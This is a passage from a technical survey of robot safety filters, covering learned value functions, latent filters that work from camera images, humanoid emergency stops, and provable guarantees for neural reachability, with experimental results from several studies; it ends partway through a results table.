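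For the braking robot, the action is the acceleration a, and V changes at a rate of −v − (v/b)a. With v = 4 m/s, b = 2 m/s², δ = 0 and α = 4 per second, the condition becomes a ≤ 2V − 2. The robot may coast until V falls to 1, 5 metres from the wall. At V = 0.5 it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at V = 0 it must brake fully. This response starts earlier and is smoother than that of the switching filter in the earlier example, which braked fully from 4.2 metres. With α = 1, it would start 8 metres from the wall. A larger α delays the response, but Hsu and colleagues' proof requires α to stay below one divided by the cycle time, which is 10 per second here. Above that limit, V could drop below zero within a single cycle.

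When the filter uses a critic, the condition is generally not linear in the action, so the filter can't solve it as a quadratic program. Nakamura and colleagues' filter instead samples up to 7,600 candidate actions from the task and safety policies. It discards every candidate that would reduce the current safety value by more than a set fraction, such as 15%, and executes the remaining candidate closest to the proposed action. If no candidate remains, the fallback takes over. On the Skittles task, this filter also prevented every spill, and success rose to 80%. The arm still stalled in the other trials, which all began from the same starting position. From there, the corrections sometimes led the arm into situations that the task policy had not learned to handle.

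### Why the slope of V matters

The switching rule needs V to be accurate near the threshold. The quadratic program also needs accurate slopes, which a network can get badly wrong even when its values are accurate. If a learned V for the braking robot contains a ripple of 0.05 sin(40v), the error is never more than 5 centimetres, so a switching filter that falls back on full braking would act at most 5 centimetres too early or too late.

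However, the ripple's slope reaches 2 in either direction. The correct slope of V with respect to speed is −2 at 4 m/s, so the learned function's slope swings between −4 and 0 as the speed changes slightly. Where the slope is 0, braking appears to have no effect on V, and the quadratic program has no solution once V is below 1. Where the slope is −4, braking appears twice as effective as it is, so at V = 0 the program commands 1 m/s² of braking when the robot needs 2. Feng and colleagues found similar ripples in a trained network.

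A different slope problem arises when the margin function comes from a classifier, a network trained on images people have labelled as safe or failed. Its output is nearly constant over the safe states and jumps at the edge of the failure set. Nakamura and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the upper limit on V's steepness is proportional to the steepness of the margin function, so a smooth margin function helps produce a smooth V. With a classifier, V may be almost flat until just before failure, which gives the filter little basis for preferring one action to another.

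An additional training term penalises steep slopes and requires no new labels. In a simulated car, it reduced the largest jump in the margin between two time steps from 1.2 to 0.17, while classification accuracy stayed about the same. On the arm, the correcting filter succeeded in 80% of trials with this term. Without it, the filter succeeded in 38%, no better than switching. Neither version spilled anything, so a test that counted only spills would not have revealed the difference.

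### When no action satisfies the condition

If V is exact and the quadratic program has only one condition, full braking satisfies it whenever V is at least δ. Errors in V or a second condition can leave the program with no solution. Suppose the braking robot carries an open cup that spills if the robot brakes harder than 1 m/s². When V is 0.25, avoiding the wall requires braking at 1.5 m/s², so no action satisfies both conditions. The conflict arises because V was computed for a robot free to brake at 2 m/s². A value function whose failure set included the spill would have slowed the robot earlier. Such conflicts are common on humanoids, where the filter must keep many body parts clear of obstacles at once. *Rethinking Robot Safety* proposes the Projected Safe Set Algorithm for these cases and demonstrates it on a real humanoid in cluttered surroundings.

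Designers often add a slack variable, σ, which lets an action miss the condition at a price:

minimise ½‖a − a_task‖² + ρσ

subject to ∇V(s) · ṡ(s, a) ≥ −α (V(s) − δ) − σ and σ ≥ 0

If the weight ρ is large enough, σ stays at zero whenever some action satisfies the original condition. If no action does, the program returns one that comes close to satisfying it. The robot with the cup needs a slack variable for each condition, and the two weights determine whether it risks hitting the wall or spilling.

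If the penalty weight on the slack σ is too small, the filter can choose an unsafe action even when a safe one exists. Zhang and colleagues use a similar penalty to train their filter. In a test with a vehicle on a line, cutting the penalty's maximum weight to a quarter reduced the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%. A program with slack also always returns an answer, so engineers need to log σ to see when the filter has stopped enforcing its condition.

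### Delay and run time

The robot keeps moving between decisions. At 15 cycles a second, a robot travelling at 4 m/s covers 0.27 metres per cycle, and either δ or the look-ahead must allow for this distance. If the filter takes 40 milliseconds to compute, the robot travels another 0.16 metres before the command takes effect. A laser scan that is a tenth of a second old adds 0.4 metres. The total is 0.83 metres, which would use up most of the 1 metre that the braking robot has to spare when it is 5 metres from the wall.

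These figures assume that the robot coasts. If it accelerates, its stopping distance grows while the gap shrinks, and V falls at a rate of v(1 + a/b). At a = b = 2 m/s², this doubles the loss, to about 0.54 metres in a single cycle at 15 Hz. To cover a total delay T by the threshold alone, a designer therefore needs roughly

δ ≥ v(1 + a_max/b) T

where a_max is the strongest acceleration available. A fixed δ has to suit the robot's top speed and is needlessly cautious at lower speeds. Many learned value functions aren't measured in metres, so designers have to tune δ by experiment. Cao and Bansal, for example, chose 0.15 in simulation to balance safety and task success.

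Look-ahead can replace part of this margin. The filter has a record of the commands already sent, so it can predict where the robot will be when the next one takes effect and evaluate V there. This prediction doesn't account for anything a person has done since the last scan. Hsu and colleagues warn that designers must also ensure safety between time steps. At 0.27 metres per cycle, a filter that checks only the end of each step could place the robot in front of a glass door at one step and behind it at the next, without detecting the collision.

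The table gives measured run times for recent image-based filters and the distance a robot moving at 4 m/s would travel in that time.

| Filter | Computation | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Bansal, three existing filters | no search over prediction errors | 17–18 ms | 0.07 m |
| Cao and Bansal, their own filter | search for the worst plausible next state | 40 ms | 0.16 m |
| Tabbara and colleagues | image processing, prediction and choice of action | 9–19 ms | 0.04–0.08 m |
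| Nakamura and colleagues, critic | 7,600 candidate actions | 10 ms | 0.04 m |
| Nakamura and colleagues, look-ahead | 30 candidate actions | 115 ms | 0.46 m |

All of Cao and Bansal's times fit within the 67 milliseconds of a 15 Hz cycle, but they were measured on an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card larger than most mobile robots can carry. Look-ahead is practical for a switching filter, which needs only one prediction per cycle. A filter that searches for the nearest safe action has to compare many candidates, and with 50 of them, Nakamura and colleagues' world model ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte card. Zhang and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to output the corrected action directly. Sampling 1,025 actions and picking the best was 18 times slower.

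Cao and Bansal also tested what happens when a filter works from old images. Their robot arm replayed recorded movements in which it failed to throw a tomato into a bin, and the filter had to prevent the failure. With images ten steps old (about two-thirds of a second), the best existing filter prevented half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's filter. Theirs becomes more cautious when its predictions stop matching the images.

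### What the fallback must achieve

An intervention helps only if the fallback can bring the robot to a state where it can remain safely. For a wheeled robot in a building where nothing else moves, braking is enough, even without a map. Hsu and colleagues prove that such a robot avoids collisions if it can always stop within space its sensors have confirmed is free. The proof doesn't cover moving obstacles, such as a car approaching the stopped robot.

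Stopping is hazardous for a humanoid because a walking robot falls over if it cuts its power, whereas an industrial arm bolted to the floor can usually do so and stay where it is. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that how fast a humanoid can stop without losing its balance depends on where it is in its stride. Designers therefore have to base its distance from people on the slowest stop, which happens when it is standing on one leg. Its software and sensors must also keep working until it has stopped, because a fault partway through can still make it fall.

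In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether an emergency stop would succeed. The stop is their fallback, and it brings a Unitree G1 to a standing pose with both feet on the ground. They took states from recordings of the robot fetching an object from a conveyor cart, simulated the fallback from each state, and labelled the state by whether the robot reached the pose without falling or hitting anything. The danger was greatest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. In most failures, the robot's upper body hit something during the stop, because the fallback had no information about the surroundings.

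On five new runs of the real robot's task, the network correctly classified 94% of the states from which stopping would fail, but only 70% of those from which stopping would succeed. A filter using this network would therefore often stop the robot unnecessarily. In simulation, when the floor's friction was raised above the training range, the network recognised 75% of the states from which stopping would fail, down from 89%. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the robot's feet gripping the floor where they would normally have slipped a little, so the sudden stop tipped the robot over.

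Safe-Stop, presented in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), also handles cases where the robot can no longer stop on two feet. It pairs a learned stopping policy with two estimators. One learns from the policy's actual outcomes to predict its probability of success. The other uses a Hamilton-Jacobi update to learn a reach-avoid value, which measures whether the robot can still reach a stable stop without failing on the way. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimators indicate that it is feasible. Otherwise it switches to a damping policy, in which the joints resist motion as the robot goes down. Requiring both estimators to agree guards against one being overconfident, but the robot will sometimes go down when it could have stayed upright. The stopping policy and the estimators don't depend on what the robot was doing before the stop, so engineers can use them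 for new tasks without retraining.

### Reducing harm when failure is unavoidable

A strong push can leave a humanoid with no action that avoids hitting someone. FAITH, Zhang and colleagues' method, handles this case with the same network that corrects ordinary actions. With the signs used here, where negative values mean failure, they train the network to choose an action a that minimises

‖a − a_task‖² + λ max{0, δ − Q(s, a)}

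If the proposed action has a Q of at least δ, leaving it unchanged makes both terms zero and is therefore the best choice. If no action reaches δ, a large λ makes the second term dominate, and the best choice is close to the action with the highest Q, the one expected to do the least harm. Zhang and colleagues prove that the exact minimiser's Q is at most D²/λ below the highest Q, where D is the largest distance between any two available actions. The trained network only approximates this minimiser.

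In simulation, a G1 robot using FAITH had to keep every part of its body out of a region representing a person. While walking, it stayed out in 99.95% of runs, compared with 80% without the filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered task return. When the simulation pushed it at the start, it stayed out in 85% of runs, compared with 22% without the filter. It had learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person, landing on its legs and torso because training had penalised contact with its head and hands most heavily.

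FAITH's advantage over simpler filters was small. The best control barrier function, based on a simplified model of the robot's movement, kept the robot out of the region in 84.5% of the pushed runs, against 85.5% for FAITH. In the runs where every method failed, the robot entered the region by an average of 0.153 metres with FAITH and 0.165 metres with the best barrier function, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs. In tests on the real robot, with boxes in place of a person, Zhang and colleagues showed it recovering from a light push and falling away from the boxes after a strong one, but they collected no failure statistics. Their measure of harm depends only on geometry, so a slow touch and a heavy blow count the same if the robot enters the region equally far.

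## Filters that work from camera images

Distance works well as a margin function for collisions because a designer can write it as a formula and a robot can measure it. Many household failures have no such formula. For the open bag of Skittles, a designer would need the position of every sweet, the shape of the soft bag, and equations for how the bag, sweets, gripper and table push on one another. The robot's cameras can't see the sweets inside the bag, so the robot couldn't evaluate the function even if someone wrote it.

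A robot can measure its distance to nearby objects, but distance is the wrong measure for preventing them from toppling. A robot that takes a mug from a crowded cupboard has to nudge the dishes around it, so a filter that kept the gripper away from them would rule out the task. A filter that allowed contact would have to account for how far each dish can tilt before it falls, which depends on the dish's shape, weight and speed.

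People can tell from a photograph whether sweets have spilled or a dish has fallen. Latent safety filters, which Nakamura and colleagues proposed in 2025, define the failure set from such judgements and learn everything else from recordings of the robot.

### From recordings to a value function

For the Skittles task, Nakamura and colleagues used two cameras to record 1,300 trajectories of a robot arm. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them. Another 150 were demonstrations of a safe grasp, and the other 150 were demonstrations that spilled the sweets. The training data had to include spills because a world model can't reliably predict a kind of outcome it wasn't trained on.

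They then trained a world model, which consists of an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns each image into a latent state, z. For this they used DINOv2, an existing vision network, and left its weights unchanged. It divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers, nearly 100,000 in all. The predictor takes the last three latent states and actions and outputs the next latent state. Training compares this output with the encoding of the next recorded image, so it requires no labels.

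The labels come in at the next step, which replaces the distance formula with a failure classifier. One researcher marked the frame in each recording at which a spill first became visible, which took about 2.5 hours for the whole set. The classifier ℓ(z) is a small network trained to minimise

average over safe images of max{0, c − ℓ(z)} + average over failed images of max{0, c + ℓ(z)}

where c is a positive constant. The error disappears once every safe image scores at least c and every failed image scores −c or less. Without c, the network could output zero for every image and have no error. The result is negative inside the failure set, as a margin function must be, but its size has no physical meaning. A score of 0.8 doesn't tell anyone how many centimetres or seconds remain before a spill.

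Finally, reinforcement learning finds V and the fallback policy, using the world model as a simulator. The update is the discounted Bellman equation described earlier, with z in place of s. Each simulated run starts from the encoding of a recorded image, because an arbitrary list of numbers usually wouldn't correspond to any image. Runs also have to be short because prediction errors build up. Nakamura and colleagues stopped them after 25 steps in their simulated car experiment. The real arm doesn't move during this stage, so training causes no spills.

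Some world models predict several possible next states. The equation then uses the average of V over these states, which is less cautious than the worst case used for disturbances. Suppose a lift is equally likely to lead to a state with V = 1 or V = −0.5. The average is 0.25, so a filter with a threshold of zero would allow a lift that fails half the time. Nakamura and colleagues point out that designers could replace the average with a more pessimistic measure. The Skittles world model predicts a single next state, so it avoids this problem but doesn't indicate how uncertain its prediction is.

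### Tests on a car, blocks and an open bag

In the simplest test, a simulated car drives at 1 m/s and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. It can go straight or turn either way in a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres. Its state has only three variables, so a grid solver can compute a nearly exact V to check the filter against. The latent filter received overhead images and the car's heading, and learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving. For comparison, Nakamura and colleagues trained a second value function with the same reinforcement learning method but gave it the car's true position and equations of motion.

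| | Learned from images | Learned from the true state |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Doomed states labelled safe | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| Safe states labelled unsafe | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Safe starting states from which the fallback avoided the obstacle | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

The F1 score combines the share of "safe" labels that are correct with the share of safe states that receive this label. The two functions were almost equally accurate, but the one learned from images made fewer dangerous errors and more cautious ones. The score of 0.984 applies only to this car and its one fixed obstacle. Nobody can calculate a comparable score for the bag of sweets, because the true V is unknown.

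Nakamura and colleagues also trained a filter on recordings in which the car never turned right. This filter labelled states as unsafe when only a right turn could have saved the car. The missing data made this filter too cautious, but missing data can also make a filter not cautious enough.

In the second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block standing between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. The task policy was trained with a penalty for toppling them but still did so in 36% of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20%, and the arm lifted the green block in all the remaining runs. In one recorded failure, the classifier did not detect the failure until step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

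The test compared the latent filter with SQRL, which estimates the probability of a future failure instead of the lowest future margin. With a 10% threshold, SQRL reduced toppling only to 28%. A 5% threshold reduced it to 22%, but the arm then completed the task safely in just 8% of runs. The latent filter was safer and interfered less with the task, though a block still fell in one run in five.

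Nakamura and colleagues first tested the Skittles filter on the real arm with a person steering. The filter blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end of the bag and slowed sideways movements enough to keep the sweets in. It did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end, which is safe.

They then used the same filter with two task policies trained on demonstrations. To produce an unsafe policy, they sealed the bag from the inside and recorded 100 lifts by its closed end. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15. Three of those runs lost a single sweet, and the fourth lost 24% of the contents. With so few runs, how much the filter reduces the number of spills is uncertain, but the remaining spills were clearly smaller. The other policy, trained on careful demonstrations,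 dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

The filter had learned from red Skittles bags on a wooden table. When the arm replayed a recorded unsafe lift, the filter also prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder produces similar numbers for all these bags because they look alike, while the predictor has learned only how Skittles bags move.

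They conclude that even a perfectly computed V would show only that the robot will do its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". V can be correct for the world model but wrong for the real bag in the gripper, so later versions also estimate how uncertain the world model is about its predictions. The filter also covers only the labeled failure. *AnySafe* (2025) relaxes this restriction by letting a user specify a new constraint with an image while the robot is running.

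### A smoother failure classifier

The correcting filters described earlier need a smoother classifier than the one above. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura and colleagues obtain it with a method borrowed from image generation. During training, they pick the latent states of one safe and one failed image and choose a random point on the straight line between them. There they add a penalty of

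(‖∇ℓ‖ − β)²

where ‖∇ℓ‖ is the steepness of ℓ at that point and β is the steepness they want. Another term raises the scores of safe images and lowers those of failed ones. Together, the two terms make ℓ climb steadily from failed images towards safe ones instead of jumping at the boundary. They would leave the whole function free to shift up or down, so a third term penalises wrong signs and keeps the zero level at the edge of the failure set.

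The gradation comes from distances between latent states, not from labels. The method therefore relies on the encoder placing states that are close to failure near images of failures in the latent space, which an encoder trained for other purposes may not do.

In a simulated driving test, only 41% of runs were safe without a filter. Every filter in the comparison raised this to at least 97%, but they differed in how much they changed the steering command, which could range from −2 to 2. Replacing the ordinary classifier with the smooth one reduced the average change per intervention from 1.3 to 1.1 for a filter that looked for the nearest safe action, but increased it from 1.5 to 2.0 for one that switched to the fallback.

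The theoretical case for smoothing is narrower than it first appears. The limit on V's steepness mentioned earlier lets V be steeper than ℓ by at most a factor of

max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL)}

where γ is the discount factor and L measures how much farther apart two nearby states can be after one step under the same action. The proof requires γL to be below 1. With a γ of 0.9999, the setting used for the original Skittles filter, nearby states may move apart by no more than about 0.01% per step. A block balanced on its edge breaks this condition, since a tiny difference in tilt decides which way it falls. For tasks of this kind, the case for smoothing depends on experiments.

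### Dangers that the camera doesn't show

For the filter to work, the latent state must contain everything that determines whether failure can still be avoided, including motion, which a single image doesn't show. A photograph of the braking robot looks the same whether or not it is moving too fast to stop. Tabbara and colleagues explain that if the robot has no speed sensor, designers must combine several past images or use a world model with a running memory.

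Some quantities don't show up in ordinary images, no matter how many there are. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested two of them, the temperature of wax and the contents of an opaque bottle, on a real robot arm.

In the wax experiment, the arm held a pan over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. The task policy left the pan where it was, so the filter had to lift it in time. Kim and colleagues used 180 recorded lifts to train one filter on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of its trials.

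The colour-only filter intervened at a lower average temperature than the other filter, but its fallback policy then left the pan on the hotplate. The world model had not learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, so the fallback policy trained inside it did not learn to lift the pan. A quantity that the filter cannot observe can therefore impair both its decision about when to intervene and its fallback policy.

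To detect such gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate how much an image reveals about the safety label. In information theory, this is the mutual information

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether a situation is safe, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the image X is known. Colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty, and infrared images removed 80%. Ordinary accuracy differed much less, at 87% for colour and 97% for infrared, because most of the images were safe and a classifier could score well by rarely predicting danger. The estimate is only a lower bound, so a low figure could also mean that the encoder has discarded information or stored it in a form that a simple classifier can't use.

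Kim and colleagues found a partial remedy that doesn't require an infrared camera on the deployed robot. They trained a world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Training had taught the model the effect of lifting the pan, but the filter still couldn't measure the wax's current temperature, so it intervened earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the filter with infrared input.

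The bottle experiment shows that colour images can be enough to detect a failure but not to predict it. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. Rice on a plate is easy to see, and colour images removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether a spill had happened. But before the spill, a full bottle looks just like an empty one. In 50 pours from a full bottle, the colour-only model assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also received data from a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once. The mutual-information test would not have revealed the problem, so Kim and colleagues also check whether predictions made 16 steps ahead give the correct safety label.

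This filter predicted the outcome of the planned movement, without a learned V, and stopped if the failure probability exceeded a threshold. Kim and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, using the 50 recorded spills and aiming to miss about 12% of them. The threshold was 24% for the model with touch and only 2% for the colour-only model. After this calibration, both filters let 7 of 50 full bottles spill, close to the target. With less information, the colour-only filter blocked far more harmless pours. It allowed 18% of pours with an empty bottle, while the filter with touch allowed 60%.

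### Choosing an image encoder

An encoder can also lose information that is visible in the image. Most latent filters use a vision network that was pretrained on a large collection of images for other purposes. Tabbara and colleagues compared five such encoders in simulation, both frozen and fine-tuned with the filter. They also trained encoders from scratch.

The most consistent encoder was the version of DINOv2 that describes the whole image with one summary vector. On the humanoid's apple-and-bowl task, episodes averaged 1.28 time steps of violation when a critic used this encoder with frozen weights, and 0.42 after further training. The DINOv2 version in the earlier comparison, which keeps a separate description of every image patch, did worse with a critic, and further training raised its average to 4.62. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the roughly 75,000 numbers it produces contain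 so much irrelevant detail that V becomes hard to learn. However, this version made the world model's predictions more accurate, which fits its better results with look-ahead.

An encoder's success in related tasks did not reliably predict how well it would work in a safety filter. VC-1, an encoder designed for robot control, had outperformed R3M on general control tasks in earlier work but sometimes did worse in a safety filter. On the humanoid task, the patch-based version of DINOv2 produced the classifier that best matched the true failure labels, but not the filter with the fewest violations. A classifier only has to recognise a failure that has already happened, whereas a filter needs features that change well before the failure.

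Further training reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons, but sometimes made task completion much less frequent. In a driving task, further training of the summary version reduced violations from 49 to 31 time steps per episode, but also reduced the share of episodes in which the car reached its goal from 44% to 26%. Without a filter, the car always completed this task.

### How much caution the latent state forces on a filter

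If an encoder maps a safe and a dangerous situation to the same latent state, a filter that uses only this state must either allow both or block both. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) use this limitation to define a measure of conservatism that requires only recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe.

Two recorded images almost never have exactly the same latent state, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall into a cell with at least one unsafe action. If 40 of 100 recorded safe actions share cells with unsafe ones, the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and blocks every recorded unsafe action must also block those 40 safe actions. Mootz and colleagues use this argument to prove that the overlap is the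 smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can block.

They tested the measure in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal past a randomly placed block. The ball's position and speed come from its own sensors, but the block appears only in the camera image. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. The three designs use the safety labels at different points in training. Each filter's threshold was calibrated to let through about 2% of unsafe actions.

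| Source of the filter's latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions due to the block let through | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels added | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

All three filters came within about 0.2 percentage points of the 2% target, but this average concealed a serious fault in the filter built on the ordinary world model. Most unsafe actions involved walls, and this filter let through 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. To find out why, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter classified the action the same way in both scenes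 of every pair, even though the block was visible in the images. The world model had learned to predict its own next latent state, which it could do well without recording where the block was. Adding safety labels to its training raised the share of pairs the filter classified correctly to only 10%, compared with 86% for the filter with the separate encoder.

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The separate encoder's filter reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. The other two filters kept wall contacts to 1% or less, mainly because they often stopped the ball altogether.

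The overlap is useful for comparing encoders, but it doesn't predict a deployed filter's refusal rate. Trained classifiers can make different decisions within a cell, which is why the first filter refused 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of 96%. The overlap also depends on how many cells the latent states are grouped into. With twice as many cells, it fell to about 85% for the ordinary world model and to 37% for the separate encoder. A classifier given the exact positions of the ball and block refused 26% of safe actions, more than the one using the separate encoder, so the way information is encoded in a latent state matters as well as the information itself. These results all come from one maze and one type of world model.

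### A humanoid with a camera and a laser scanner

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis, compares filters that use a camera, a laser scanner or both on the Unitree G1. Each filter changes only the robot's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and a separate controller moves the joints. The failure set contains every state in which the robot is less than a metre from an obstacle. Li trained the filters in a simulated copy of a laboratory, with blue bins as obstacles, then tested them on the real robot in ten fixed layouts with a bin close to the robot's straight path to the goal.

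The filters performed worse on the real robot, so Li recorded 157 trajectories while steering it by remote control and used them to continue training the value networks and fallback policies, leaving the image and laser encoders unchanged. The table shows how often the robot collided when using the filter versions without a world model.

| Filter input | Simulation | Real robot, before further training | Real robot, after further training |
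|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Camera | 30% | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Laser scanner | 20% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Both | 18% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The simulated and real figures aren't directly comparable, because some simulated layouts had no obstacle, while the real ones always had a bin near the path. Even so, the camera-based filter transferred poorly. Before further training, it prevented only two of the ten collisions, and afterwards it still failed in half of the layouts. Adding a world model prevented only one more collision for the further-trained camera-based filter and no more for the other two.

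The laser scanner has an advantage in this task because it measures the distance that defines the failure set, while a filter with only a camera has to infer that distance from the image. Ten runs per filter are too few to show whether combining the two sensors is better than using the scanner alone. After further training, each filter collided once, and the combined filter reached its goal in eight runs, compared with seven for the scanner-only filter. Every real-world test used the same kind of blue bin as the obstacle, and Li lists generalising the camera-based filter to other obstacles as future work.

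## What can be guaranteed when the value function is learned

The filters described so far made failures rarer in tests, and some prevented them altogether, but passing every test doesn't prove that the next run will be safe. Hsu and colleagues prove that any filter with a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule is safe if it meets certain conditions, however those parts were obtained. A learned value function generally fails to meet one of these conditions, but researchers have found several ways to recover part of the guarantee.

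### The safety filter theorem

A state is viable if the fallback policy can take over there and keep the robot out of the failure set forever, under any disturbances within the stated bounds. The theorem requires that the monitor accept an action only if the robot is outside the failure set and every state the action could lead to is viable. The monitor may also reject safe actions. Whenever the monitor accepts the fallback's action, the intervention rule must send only accepted actions to the motors. If both requirements hold and the monitor accepts the fallback's action at the start, no task policy can bring the robot into the failure set.

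A filter that switches between two policies provably keeps the robot out of the failure set if the robot starts in a viable state. In each cycle, the monitor accepts the task policy's proposed action only if the next state is viable. If it rejects the action, the fallback takes over from a viable state, and the next state is again viable. The robot is therefore in a viable state at every cycle, and no viable state lies in the failure set. The proof holds for any task policy, including a badly trained network or a person trying to crash the robot.

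The guarantee also assumes that the dynamics model is right, or that its errors stay within the disturbance bounds, as they did not when the robot braked on the slippery floor. The failure set must include every failure that matters, unlike the one that left out the pitcher and the snagged cord. The robot must also have enough information about its state. Hsu and colleagues allow for uncertain sensing by requiring the monitor to reject an action unless it is safe from every state consistent with the sensor readings so far. The arm that watched hot wax with an ordinary camera could not have made that check.

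Learning the value function affects the remaining condition, that the monitor never accepts an unsafe action. Hsu and colleagues write that filters whose monitors are neural networks "come with no guarantees", although they have been useful in practice.

A single overestimate of V can cause a collision. Suppose the braking robot is 4.2 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, where V is 0.2 metres. Coasting for one more cycle would take it to 3.8 metres, where V is −0.2 metres. If the network is exact everywhere except near that second state, where its output is 0.3 metres too high, the filter computes +0.1 metres and lets the robot coast. Even if the filter then brakes fully and every later estimate is exact, the robot hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

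A learned fallback can also invalidate the safety guarantee, even when V is exact. If the fallback brakes less well than the best possible policy, the monitor will accept actions that the fallback cannot recover from.

### Proofs about the network

Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, proves that DeepReach can in principle find the true value function V. Networks exist whose largest error in the HJ equation is arbitrarily small, and if training drives this error to zero, the network's output converges uniformly to V on any bounded region of states.

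This result does not certify a trained network, because its error is never zero. The theorem covers only the limit as the error goes to zero and gives no bound on how far V can be off when some error remains. The largest error is also not known exactly, since training measures the error only at sampled points. Finally, the proof assumes that V is smooth, but many value functions have creases, for example where the best way around an obstacle changes from left to right.

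The original DeepReach minimises an average error, which can be small even if the network is badly wrong in one small region. Hofgard tested an existing network that had been trained for about 16 hours on a problem with two aircraft on a possible collision course. It was least accurate when the aircraft flew straight at each other. Five more minutes of training to reduce the largest sampled error, instead of the average, noticeably improved the network.

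A stronger result applies to one particular network. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove that if the network's error at the end time T is at most ε₁ and its error in the equation is at most ε₂ everywhere, then

|V_network − V| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ (T − t)

With ε₁ = 0.02 metres, ε₂ = 0.05 metres per second and two seconds remaining, the network's error is at most 0.12 metres. A filter that subtracted this amount from every output would never classify a state as safe if failure within those two seconds was unavoidable.

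To establish the two limits, Solanki and colleagues use a solver that checks whole ranges of states instead of samples. It searches for a state and time at which the error exceeds the limit. If it finds one, they train the network further on nearby points and run the solver again. If it proves that none exists, the limit holds throughout the region. They describe this search as computationally intensive, and their worked case has two state variables, a position and a speed. A grid solver handles problems of that size easily, so they have yet to show that the method can certify the large networks for which it would be most useful.

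### Networks trained to underestimate

Only overestimates of V invalidate the theorem's guarantee, but DeepReach's training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. In a pursuit problem with two aircraft and six state variables, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found in *ConDR* that DeepReach's output was at or below the true V at 47% of states. Their method, Conservative DeepReach (ConDR), raised this to 99%.

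ConDR relies on a mathematical fact about the HJ equation. A function that equals ℓ at the end time can't lie above the true V anywhere if it satisfies two inequalities at all states and times:

V_network ≤ ℓ

∂V_network/∂τ ≤ max over a of (∇V_network · ṡ)

τ is the time remaining, and the right side of the second line also includes the worst disturbance if the model has one. Givens and colleagues satisfy the first inequality by defining the network's output as ℓ minus τ times a positive number, so it can't exceed ℓ whatever the weights are. For the second, they train the network to keep the left side at least a margin ε below the right. Another training term penalises values that are lower than necessary, because otherwise the network could satisfy both inequalities by labelling every state unsafe.

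Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this modified problem lies between V − ετ and V. With ε = 0.1 metres per second and three seconds remaining, it would be at most 0.3 metres too low. The proof covers only the exact solution, which the trained network approximates. In their four test problems, the network still violated an inequality at 1 to 3% of sampled points, compared with 25 to 52% for DeepReach and another recent method.

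The margin also covers small errors in the dynamics, provided the network keeps the margin everywhere. Suppose the braking robot decelerates at 1.95 m/s² instead of 2. At a speed of 4 m/s, the rate of change of V then differs from the model's by 0.1 metres per second, so an ε of 0.1 is just enough. On the slippery floor, where the robot decelerates at 1 m/s², the difference at the same speed is 2 metres per second. An ε that large could lower V by two metres for every second of the horizon, which would make the robot nearly useless on dry floors.

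The table shows how often simulated vehicles collided when a filter used each network. In the two aircraft problems, an adversary steered the other aircraft and all runs began in states known to be safe. In the last two problems, nobody can compute the true V, so some collisions may have been unavoidable.

| Problem | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
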